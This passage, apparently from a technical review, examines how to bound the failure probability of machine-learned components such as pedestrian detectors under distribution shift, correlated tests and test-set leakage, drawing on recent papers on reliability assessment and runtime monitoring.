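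When inputs have many features, a small shift in each can produce a very large S. Suppose an input has 100 independent features, each with a largest density ratio of 1.1. The largest ratio for the whole input, S, is then 1.1^100, or about 14,000. A run of 4,603 tests would count as about a third of a test, and restoring the original bound would take about 63 million tests.

The maximum density ratio of 14,000 exaggerates the danger, because the input that has it may almost never occur. Suppose that each of 100 features is independently present in half of the test inputs and in 55% of deployment inputs. The ratio reaches 14,000 only when all 100 features are present, which has a probability of around 10⁻²⁶ in deployment. A more realistic worst case is a system that fails whenever at least 66 of the features are present. Its pfd is about 0.0009 on the test profile and 0.017 in deployment, which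 is 19 times higher. This is still serious, since a system that meets a target of 10⁻³ in testing could miss it by a factor of 17 in deployment after a change that is barely visible in any single feature. But to use 19 instead of 14,000, the assessor has to know how the density ratio is distributed over all the inputs, not just its maximum.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied another type of guarantee, for systems that may decline to answer. The operator promises both that few of the answers given will be wrong and that the system will answer at least a certain share of queries. They found that if the certifier knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, no procedure can certify everything that known ratios would allow, however large the samples. They avoid this problem by fixing a set of strata in advance and assuming that the shift follows them exactly,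 which is much like Bishop and Povyakalo's reliance on classes.

Even with these strata, the method issued far fewer certificates when the ratios were estimated from data. In an audit of 1,024 settings, it issued a certificate in 583 with exact ratios and in only eight with estimated ratios. None of the certificates was wrong. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to a real change of material, from the SQuAD question-answering dataset to questions about news articles, it did not issue a certificate.

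Density ratios also can't show whether the correct answers have changed. If a company decides that its detector must treat people on electric scooters as pedestrians, the pfd may rise even though the same images arrive in the same proportions. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) points out that a bound without an assumption about the answers contains a term that nobody can estimate from unlabelled deployment data.

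*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures both problems for systems that answer only when they are sufficiently sure. In CLINC, a collection of user requests, 6.25% of the evaluation pool was out of scope, compared with 18.18% of the official test mixture. In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, S would be about 2.9. When the out-of-scope share rose to 30%, the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the outcomes changed for the same inputs, there was no change in the inputs for reweighting to correct. At a shift severity of 5%, recalibrating on newly labelled data restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the recalibrated system stopped answering.

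### Limiting the shift by a distance

An assessor can assume that the deployment distribution lies within a certain distance of the test distribution, and then find the worst pfd that any distribution within that distance could produce. This avoids listing classes, estimating density ratios or identifying which demands become more common, but someone still has to specify the distance. To support a strict claim, that distance must be very small.

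The simplest measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of demands. Since the demands on which a system fails are one such set, the pfd in deployment can't exceed the pfd on the test profile plus the total variation distance. To claim a pfd below 10⁻³ from this bound, the assessor needs a total variation distance below 10⁻³, even if the system never fails on the test profile. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same distance to limit how much a robot's safety guarantee can weaken, but applies it only to the distribution of the robot's error states. If the robot starts farther from the obstacles, the guarantee is largely unaffected as long as its errors occur in much the same states as before.

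Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two probability densities and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no inputs. Their bound treats the model as a black box and needs only a limit on how large the loss can be, so it covers plain success or failure and works for large image networks. For a pfd of e on the test profile and a Hellinger distance of at most ρ, it becomes:

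pfd in deployment ≤ e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) × √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e)

If e is 10⁻³, the pfd can rise to about 2.1 × 10⁻³ at a distance of 0.01 and to 3 × 10⁻² at a distance of 0.1. These distances cover changes in the correct answers as well as in the inputs if the assessor measures them over both. Weber and colleagues do not give the value of ρ for a future deployment, and an assessor can't determine it from samples of the test distribution alone.

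The table below applies the bounds to Bishop and Povyakalo's five-class example, in which class 3 grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands. The table's last two rows are not from any of the papers.

| What the assessor knows about the shift | 95% bound on the pfd in deployment |
|---|---|
| There is none | 0.1% |
| The new share of every class (exact calculation) | 4.0% |
| S is at most 51 | 5.1% |
| The Hellinger distance is at most 0.201 | 9.7% |
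| The total variation distance is at most 0.1 | 10.1% |

The bounds based on distances are weaker because they allow for the system failing on every one of the extra 10% of demands. Six tests from class 3 without a failure are weak evidence, but they make that unlikely.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over deployment demands, and the Hellinger distance are both f-divergences. If deployment includes inputs that were impossible under the test distribution, the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite, but the Hellinger distance remains finite. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, object that f-divergences can't handle such inputs. Of these two measures, the objection applies only to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

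A shift with a small average divergence can also change rare events a lot, which may matter for a claim about rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that neither the Kullback–Leibler divergence nor the Wasserstein distance (explained below) controls the level that only one outcome in N exceeds. The construction moves a fraction 2/N of the distribution far into the tail. When N is one million, this can raise the one-in-a-million level from 13.8 to at least 18.8, while both measures stay below 0.00004.

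### Bounds that use the distance between inputs

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the inputs must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, a slightly darker version of a test image is close to the original, even if the darker version never occurred in testing. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) describes the standard form of the bound as the average loss in testing plus the Wasserstein distance multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the loss can change from one input to a nearby one.

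This form doesn't suit a pfd, because a system can succeed on one input and fail on an almost identical one, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. Replacing pass or fail with a smoother measure of loss doesn't solve the problem for large networks. Weber and colleagues note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is generally intractable for networks with a common type of unit, and that the resulting bounds are often too loose to be useful. The bound also requires the correct answers to vary smoothly with the input. Gokavarapu and colleagues try to derive a bound from the smoothness of the network alone, but their proof compares two inputs using the label of only one, so it fails where a small change in the image changes the correct answer.

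Chu's bound doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, so it can be used for pass-or-fail outcomes. If the system passes every test, and every demand on which it fails is at least a distance d from every test demand, the bound limits the probability of failure on demand (pfd) to the Wasserstein distance between the test and deployment distributions divided by d. A pfd claim of 10⁻³ then requires that Wasserstein distance to be at most a thousandth of d.

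That distance has to be measured from the finite set of tests, which differs from the distribution that produced it even when there is no shift. According to Chu, the allowance needed for this difference shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/k), where N is the number of tests and k is the number of input dimensions. In 100 dimensions, halving the allowance would take 2^100 times as many tests.

Aolaritei and colleagues combine the two kinds of change. In their Lévy–Prokhorov model, every input can move by up to a distance ε, and a fraction ρ of the inputs can change in any way. They applied it to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers containing the right one with a chosen probability, and tested it on image collections, including wildlife-camera photographs. For a pfd, the model gives a bound equal to the share of test demands within ε of a failure, plus ρ.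 The first term requires evidence that the system still works when the test inputs change slightly, and ρ must be below 10⁻³ for the usual claim.

An assumed distance can be smaller if the system measures some of the shift as it runs. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) plan a vehicle's path among moving obstacles by observing a quantity such as traffic density and generating synthetic data to match it. They then widen the safety margins to allow for differences between the synthetic data and the real environment. In simulation, their planner had fewer safety violations than one calibrated on a fixed dataset. The guarantee still depends on an assumed limit on how far the synthetic data can be from real traffic.

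## How well can the demands on a learned component be known, before and during deployment?

The bounds for a shifted profile all depend on some fact about deployment that test results can't provide, such as each class's share of demands or a limit on the size of the shift. For a reactor, engineers can estimate the shares from a short list of initiating events, the faults and plant conditions that require a trip.

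No such list exists for a pedestrian detector. Someone has to decide whether to sort the camera images by weather, type of street, what the pedestrians are wearing or something else. Free text is even harder to sort, because topic, language, length and the writer's purpose are all plausible criteria to start with.

The choice of classes affects the bound. A class's ratio of deployment share to test share is an average over everything in the class, so splitting a class can raise the scale factor S but never lower it. An assessor who uses a few broad classes may therefore find less shift than one who uses many narrow classes, for the same system on the same roads.

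### Dividing the operational design domain into situations

Engineers usually start from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system should work. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive these conditions for an automated valet parking system from its hazards. They list the system's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions each one depends on. They then trace the possible causes of a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, through a fault tree until they reach factors a sensor can measure, such as rainfall or the car's speed.

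Each measurement then gets numerical boundaries. Fog has five levels, from visibility above 1,610 metres to visibility below 60 metres. Together with two levels of vehicle lighting, five of ambient light, and three each of rain, snow and speed, these give 1,350 combinations, excluding road type and sun angle.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the boundaries by fitting a decision tree to simulation runs. The rules they publish overlap. For some combinations of lighting, visibility and sun angle, a car driving at 60 km/h in light rain is inside the domain under one rule and outside it under another. Anyone relying on the boundaries would first have to resolve such conflicts.

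Starting from hazards makes the classes more likely to differ in ways that matter for safety. But the class boundaries don't give the frequency of each combination, and bounding the probability of failure on demand (pfd) requires those frequencies.

### Modelling how often each situation occurs

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* assigns a probability to every class. Its simplest example is a classifier that correctly identifies 85% of dogs and 95% of cats. A tester with 100 dog images and 900 cat images will measure an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 900 dog images and 100 cat images will measure 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%.

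Either tester can reach 90.7% by reweighting the results, but this loses some precision. If the first tester reweights, the 100 dog images must represent three sevenths of all demands. By a standard calculation that is not in the paper, the tester's 1,000 images then give about as much precision as 335 in the right proportions. The paper warns that reweighting changes the significance of the results.

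Reweighting also requires a model of the domain at least as detailed as the labels on the test cases, and some tests for every situation that occurs with appreciable probability.

The frequencies are harder to get than the example suggests. The ratio of three to four describes pets in Germany, but the system's demands are photographs. A camera in a park would probably photograph many more dogs than cats, while one in a living room might not. The same problem arises with a vehicle, because weather records give the share of hours with rain but not the share of pedestrian encounters that happen in rain.

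For a realistic domain, nobody could write down a probability for each combination by hand. In the paper's method, engineers instead give the frequency of each property and describe how the properties depend on each other, and an algorithm works out the probabilities of the combinations. The dependencies matter because the separate frequencies don't determine how often properties occur together. For example, if 10% of demands occur in rain and 40% in darkness, anywhere from 0% to 10% could occur in both. The share is 4% if rain and darkness are independent, so an engineer who wrongly assumes independence could underestimate it by a factor of 2.5, and that error would carry over directly into S.

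The paper's rule is to keep dividing the classes until all samples within a class have about the same failure rate. An engineer can't check this without knowing the failure rates, which the tests are supposed to measure. The paper concedes that one can hardly define such a division systematically with realistic resources, but argues that an approximate model is still better than none. That is reasonable for comparing two detectors, but an approximate model could make a claimed upper bound on the pfd too low.

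Even when the frequencies are correct, an average failure rate can hide a rate that is too high for one group. In another of the paper's examples, a train may fail to detect people on the track at most once in 10⁸ cases. A system that misses light-skinned people once in 10¹⁰ cases and dark-skinned people twice in 10⁸ meets this requirement if the two groups are equally common. The paper argues that the requirement should hold for each group separately, so testers need a separate sample for each.

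### Separate failure rates for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each situation and updates it as the system operates. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a vehicle without controlling it. Each component has a contract, whose assumptions describe which situation the component is probably in and whose guarantees describe how reliably it works in each situation.

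For a situation with r successes and s failures, the evidence splits into three parts that add up to one:

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

With a neutral starting point, half of the uncertainty counts towards success, so the expected success rate after r successes and s failures is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A uniform Bayesian prior gives the same figure.

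A vehicle cannot always identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to dry weather and 20% to rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for dry weather and 0.2 to the count for rain. An overall guarantee weights each situation by how often it occurs.

Herd and colleagues first tried the method in a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had moved close to the true rates, though those for rarer situations remained more uncertain. The simulation gave the method the true situation every time and kept each failure rate fixed, so this checks that the updating works when its assumptions hold.

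They then applied it to a YOLOv12 object detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They counted each labelled person in the validation images as one trial.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
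| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The detector misses about a third of the people, which is far above a pfd of 10⁻³. However, this miss rate counts a distant, mostly hidden person the same as one standing in front of the car, so it does not measure dangerous failures.

The pooled detection rate does not show how poorly the detector may perform in fog. If the 22 fog cases in Herd and colleagues' data are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the pooled rate. This is too little evidence to measure the rate precisely, but enough to suspect that the detector is much worse in fog. Herd and colleagues judge the result less harshly, using fog at dawn or dusk as an example of a situation where detection seems adequate but needs more testing.

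When they combined the situations into one overall guarantee, the expected detection rate stayed at 65.3% and the uncertainty grew 21-fold. Across the four object classes they compared, it grew 15- to 25-fold. The rate stayed the same because the situation frequencies came from the same images as the detection results, so BDD100K's proportions served as the operational profile. If fog at dawn or dusk rose from 0.09% of the trials to 10%, S would be about 112, and the expected detection rate would fall to about 61%.

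When there is very little evidence about a situation, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The data contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method still gives an expected detection rate of one third, which comes entirely from the prior. Misidentifying the situation can also make a rare situation look safer than it is. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the record for fog at dawn, and even small amounts noticeably improved the estimate for fog.

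Supporting a strict claim this way would take a lot of data. In a situation with n successes and no failures, the expected failure probability is 1/(n + 2), so it takes 998 failure-free cases to reach 10⁻³. Reaching that level for all 1,350 combinations in the valet parking example would take about 1.35 million cases. Fewer cases could be enough for rare situations, since they contribute little to the overall pfd, but only if the assessor has good evidence that they are rare.

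### Does the failure rate stay the same within a situation?

Reweighting and CUBICS both assume that the failure rate in each situation stays the same when the mix of situations changes. Herd and colleagues list this as a limitation, and add that their method never discounts old results, so it could still report high confidence after the failure rate has risen.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split a change in performance into two parts. For a failure rate, the split is:

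change = (effect of the new mix at the old failure rates) + (effect of the new failure rates at the new mix)

Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 1% at night, and night makes up 5% of the tests. Its overall failure rate is 0.145%. If night grows to 20% of demands, the rate rises to 0.28%, and reweighting would predict this. If the failure rate at night also rises to 3%, because the new streets are unlit, the overall rate becomes 0.68%. Reweighting would not predict this second increase, which is about three times as large as the first.

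The second part includes any concept shift, a change in the relation between input and correct answer. Covariate shift can also contribute to it if the classes are broad. On the unlit streets, the correct answers haven't changed, but an assessor who records only "night" sees a higher failure rate for that class.

Measurements on real data show that how much the inputs change is a poor guide to how much failures change. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows a fraud classifier over four later periods. In each period, between 54% and 70% of its 376 input features changed significantly, but its performance never dropped significantly. The paper notes that stable performance alone doesn't rule out concept shift, but a further test found no sign of it either.

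*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports results for eight tasks on business records, with labels such as payment terms and shipping point. Three of the tasks had the same score for average feature shift, 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because they share their inputs. But their accuracy changed by 8.7%, 13.1% and 63.4%, and not all in the same direction. The other five tasks had a score of 0.50, and their accuracy changed by between 0.2% and 11.9%. The table labels these changes as drops but defines them as test accuracy minus validation accuracy, so it is unclear which tasks got worse. Either way, an assessor who saw only the inputs could not have predicted the size of the change.

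The paper classifies four of the eight tasks as a mixture of covariate and concept shift. That mixture may be common. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift was the main cause of performance loss across a wide range of real examples.

A small average change in performance can also hide a large one in a subgroup. Singh and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an algorithm that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The difference could be concentrated in patients with one disease. Their method, called SHIFT, tests whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance in any subgroup above a chosen size. It needs patient outcomes from both hospitals, so it can diagnose a decline only after someone has collected them at the new site.

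All these studies measure changes in ordinary accuracy, where one percentage point seems minor but is ten times the failure probability allowed by a claimed pfd of 10⁻³. The fraud result is encouraging, but finding no significant drop in accuracy is very weak evidence that a failure rate has stayed below one in a thousand.

### Monitoring a component in service

The most direct way to check a failure rate in service is to have people label a sample of deployment demands and count the failures. If the pfd doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the expected number of failures in 10,000 labelled demands rises from 10 to 20. An operator who raises an alarm at 16 or more failures has an 84% chance of detecting the increase, and about a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. But by then the system has handled at least 10,000 demands at the higher failure rate, and the labels may take a long time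 to arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses this problem of delayed or incomplete feedback by trying to estimate current performance without current labels.

Many monitors check only the inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that statistical tests on individual features don't measure the model's performance, so they can raise false alarms. The fraud classifier would have set off such a monitor in all four periods.

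SafeML is a monitor that uses statistical distances between incoming data and training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to traffic signs in a simulated convoy of vehicles. After the network classifies a sign, the monitor computes the Wasserstein distance between the colour values in the image and those in the training images of that sign, separately for each of the three colour channels. It then estimates by resampling how often a distance that large would arise by chance. If that probability is 1% or less in any channel, the monitor flags the classification as unreliable and the convoy switches to a more cautious mode.

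In a table of ten cases, the monitor flagged all six wrong answers and two of the four correct ones. The sample is too small and selective to give a detection rate. Arshadizadeh and colleagues mention that the monitor occasionally misses errors, but not how often. Comparing colours should work well for dark or obscured images, such as the one they show. It seems less suited to catching a misread number, because a 60 sign and an 80 sign contain nearly the same amount of each colour.

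Out-of-distribution detectors use the network itself to judge whether an input is unfamiliar. Some measure how far the network's internal features for an input lie from those of the training data. Others measure how uncertain the network is about its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measurement shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, while an ordinary but ambiguous photograph of a cat can leave it unsure.

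They demonstrate the first problem with a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, a standard distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. The network had never needed to learn to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily.

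Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on familiar images and on unfamiliar ones, which a real detector would not have. On difficult datasets, even these classifiers could not fully separate the two using the network's features. Restricting a distance-based detector to the most useful features improved its score by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made it worse at detecting others. A developer who tunes a detector on the unfamiliar inputs they can think of may therefore make it worse at detecting the rest.

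Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar demands were rare. If one demand in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. A vehicle could slow down at every alarm, but operators might switch off a monitor that stops a useful service this often.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting failures are separate tasks, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) emphasises, although the same score can serve for both. A pedestrian detector can miss someone who looks ordinary and detect someone who looks unusual. If a monitor reports that this month's images resemble the test images, that supports applying the test results to them, but the evidence that failures are rare still has to come from the tests or from labelled demands.

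Some monitors try to estimate failures more directly by checking whether different models agree. Models that fit the training data equally well should give similar answers on inputs where those data determine the answer, and may disagree on others. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses this disagreement, partly because detectors of distribution shift give false alarms when the shift is harmless. It proves that its method detects harmful shifts, but only under certain assumptions about how the distribution changes. Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models make, and it won't change if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same.

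### What a monitored claim can assert

A monitor also needs time to detect a new class of demand. Suppose a previously absent class now makes up one demand in 10,000. By the same calculation as for failure-free tests, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29,956 independent demands. If each pedestrian is one demand, a vehicle that meets 100 pedestrians a day would take about 300 days. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles would take about seven hours if their demands were independent, but they are not independent when all the vehicles are in the same city and the same weather. The component might also fail the first time the new class appears.

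An operator also learns little about how the system performs on the class from a single example. Collecting the 47 examples per class from the earlier calculation would take about 470,000 demands.

The calculation assumes that somebody knows which classes to look for. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, can help with classes that nobody has listed. It estimates the share of demands that belong to unseen classes by dividing the number of classes seen exactly once by the total number of demands seen. If 30 classes have each appeared once in 30,000 demands, about one demand in 1,000 will be of a new class. But people still have to recognise each new class as new, and the estimate describes the recent past, so it does not account for a new type of vehicle that goes on sale next year.

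Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put demands outside the intended scope into the bound explicitly. Let e be the upper bound on the failure probability within the scope, from testing, and let u be the share of demands outside it. Since nobody can test those demands representatively, they assume that the system fails on all of them:

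probability of a dangerous failure ≤ e(1 − u) + u

This has the same form as Bloomfield and Littlewood's bound for a single leg, except that a share of demands replaces the doubt about the assumptions.

Kläs and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany and may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning. If the car might cross into France or meet a redesigned sign in 0.05% of cases, the tests have to show a failure probability of at most 0.15%. A runtime check on the component's answers can loosen this requirement. Kläs and colleagues suppose that the check catches 85 of about 200 failures in testing, and they cautiously assume that it will catch 30% in use. The tests then have to show a failure probability of at most about 0.21%.

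They give no such credit to advanced out-of-scope detectors. A developer can measure how often a detector raises false alarms on images from Germany, but has no representative sample of everything outside the scope, so can't establish how much of it the detector would catch. They still recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence, but leaving them out of the calculation. Li and colleagues found that the best features for one type of unfamiliar image did poorly on others, which supports this caution.

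Engineers can, however, estimate how reliably a position check works. If half of the out-of-scope demands occur abroad and GPS detects 99% of those, the requirement on the tests relaxes further, to about 0.25%. The position check cannot detect out-of-scope demands inside Germany, such as a redesigned sign.

The value of u comes from both fleet data and expert judgement, and Kläs and colleagues say statistics alone will usually not be enough to derive it. They also let u grow over time, as signs and streets change. If an assessor is only 90% sure that u is at most 0.05%, the remaining 10% is assumption doubt, which limits the testing leg to 90% confidence.

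An operator could then claim that the component misses at most 0.2% of stop signs while the car is in Germany and the shares of night, rain and fog stay within stated limits. The car can check its position directly, and it can estimate the shares from recent demands if it identifies the conditions correctly. The operator has to assume that the failure rate at night is still what it was in testing until somebody labels enough night-time images from service. The claim also depends on what the car does when a condition no longer holds, since an alarm on a motorway reduces the risk only if the car can slow down safely or hand over to a driver who is paying attention.

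## Are test results on a learned component independent, and are its failures recognised?

Even when the test demands match deployment perfectly, the confidence bound depends on the tests being independent and on testers noticing every failure. Tests of a pedestrian detector often meet neither condition, mainly because of how people collect and label images.

### How many independent tests does a dataset contain?

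If a detector misses someone in a dark coat in one video frame, it will probably miss them in the next. So an assessor learns much less from 300 frames of a ten-second clip than from 300 frames taken on different days. Medical records have the same problem, because patients at one hospital share scanners, staff and record-keeping habits.

Suppose the tests come in clusters of m, and any two outcomes in a cluster have correlation ρ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the effect on the number of successes in a cluster. If each test succeeds with probability s, it contributes a variance of s(1 − s), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρs(1 − s). The total is:

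ms(1 − s) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would measure the failure rate equally well.

Suppose a detector is tested on 300,000 frames, in 1,000 clips of 300, and results within a clip have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.3, or 90.7, so the frames count as about 3,300 independent tests. That is fewer than the 4,603 failure-free tests needed to claim a failure probability below 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. If the detector passes on every frame, the 99% upper bound on its failure probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻³. Treating the frames as independent would give 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

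The design effect is safe to use here, even though it concerns the variance of a failure rate and the bound depends on the probability of a run without failures. If the pfd per frame is a small number q, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a clip with this correlation contains at least one failure with a probability of at least about 3.3q. A thousand clips without failures are therefore worth at least about 3,300 independent tests.

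Longer clips hardly help, because a cluster can never count as more than 1/ρ independent tests. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for correlated human judgements. Ten frames from each of the 1,000 clips count as about 2,700 tests, and the other 290 frames per clip add only about 600. Reaching 4,603 would take about 1,400 clips. Even a small correlation matters in large clusters. With 1,000 records from each of ten hospitals and a correlation of 0.01, the 10,000 records count as about 910 tests, and more records from those hospitals could never raise this above 1,000.

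Measured correlations can be much higher. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a study of drone behaviour, used 176 sequences from 22 flight programs. Correlations of 0.680 and 0.826 in two measures of motion reduced the effective number of sequences to about 31 and 26. These correlations are for the drones' movements, but a recogniser's failures might be more or less correlated.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calculates error margins for 6,019 frames from 150 driving scenes by resampling whole scenes. This works for ordinary performance measures, but it is useless after a run without failures, because every resample is also free of failures and the error margin is zero.

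A test run without failures can't be used to estimate the correlation between failures, so an assessor has to estimate it from other evidence, such as the failures of earlier versions. The simplest way to avoid needing this estimate is to treat each whole clip as one demand. A thousand clips without a failure then support a 99% upper bound of about 0.46% on the probability of failure per clip. This bound assumes that the clips are independent of each other, which is doubtful if they all come from one city in one summer.

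### The cost of doubting independence

An assessor may be unsure whether the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes this doubt in the calculation. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes a few stated beliefs and gives the worst result consistent with them.

Their model has two unknowns, the pfd x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The tests are independent if λ equals x, and successes and failures cluster if λ is larger. A run of n successes has the probability:

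(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

A system with a pfd of 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 tests if they are independent, and a 63% chance if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, the chance is 99.9% for any number of tests, because a system that passes the first test passes all the rest.

Salako and Zhao apply the model to a nuclear protection system with a target pfd of 10⁻⁴. They imagine three assessors whose initial confidence in the target is 60%, 63% and 83%. In the main example, each assessor sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated. At first, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs stays close to the figure for independent tests as failure-free tests accumulate. It then peaks and falls towards zero, and only the belief in positive correlation causes the fall.

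A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), requires less from the assessor, who only has to state a confidence that the pfd meets some stricter engineering goal. The table applies the paper's formula to an assessor who is initially 75% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim that it is at most 10⁻⁴. The 5% in the last column is illustrative.

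| Failure-free tests | Guaranteed confidence, tests independent | Guaranteed confidence, 5% belief in positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ would normally fail about ten times in a million tests, so even that pfd is an unlikely explanation for a million clean tests. Perfect correlation explains the record much better, and in practice it could mean that the tests were all easy or that the oracle was missing failures.

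The fall to almost nothing shouldn't be read as advice to lose faith in a system because it keeps working. The figure is a minimum, and the worst case behind it puts the pfd of a good system at exactly 10⁻⁵. An assessor who thinks the system may be completely free of faults avoids the fall. If θ is their initial confidence in that, φ their belief in positive correlation and b the claimed bound, the guaranteed confidence rises towards:

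θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

With θ at 70% and φ at 5%, the limit is 93%. Raising it to 99% would require φ to be below about 0.7%. A simple trip program could conceivably be free of faults, but Salako and Zhao don't expect this of autonomous vehicles, which rely on machine learning.

Without it, a very small doubt about independence can make the bound useless. In their example with 100,000 failure-free tests and an engineering goal of 10⁻⁵, the 99% bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. With a 0.35% belief in positive correlation, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. The increase is abrupt, since their formula gives only about 8 × 10⁻⁵ for a belief of 0.25%. This calculation assumes 70% initial confidence in the goal, which reproduces the 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ bound.

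A network with fixed parameters that processes each image separately carries no state between demands, like a trip system reset after every demand. Its test results are therefore independent as long as the testers draw the demands independently, so good records of how they chose the images can support the bound more than testing another 100,000 frames.

### Tests that the developers have already used

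Even independent tests are poor evidence if the component was trained on them, because a network can reproduce memorised answers. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts both exact copies of test items and training data from the same distribution as contamination. For a pfd claim, only copies and near-copies matter. Training data from the deployment distribution are desirable, as long as the test demands are drawn separately.

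*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks for language models. Some base models, which have not been fine-tuned, reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. When the leaked items earned no credit, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. For a pedestrian detector, leakage is more likely to come from neighbouring frames of one clip appearing in both the training set and the test set. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, notes that with any such overlap, accuracy reflects both memorisation and generalisation in unknown proportions.

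The cautious remedy is to discard the affected tests. If a fifth of 4,603 failure-free tests have near-copies in the training data, 3,682 remain and the 99% bound rises to 1.25 × 10⁻³. The remaining tests must still match the operational profile, and they may not if the discarded tests were mostly of one type.

Developers can also adapt a component to a test set without training on it. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 4,603 demands and keep the first that passes. If every version has a pfd of 10⁻³, the chance that at least one passes by luck could be as high as 20%. Dividing the tolerated 1% chance of a lucky pass among the 20 versions restores the 99% confidence but requires about 7,600 tests.

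This correction works only if the developers learn nothing except whether each version passed. An independent tester could keep the images secret and use the same 7,600 for all 20 versions. Using 20 fresh sets of 4,603 instead would require about 92,000 labelled images and wouldn't reduce the 20% risk. But once developers study the failures and collect similar images for training, the component depends partly on the test set, and dividing by 20 is no longer enough. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports overfitting to benchmarks in recent model releases.

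### When the label is wrong

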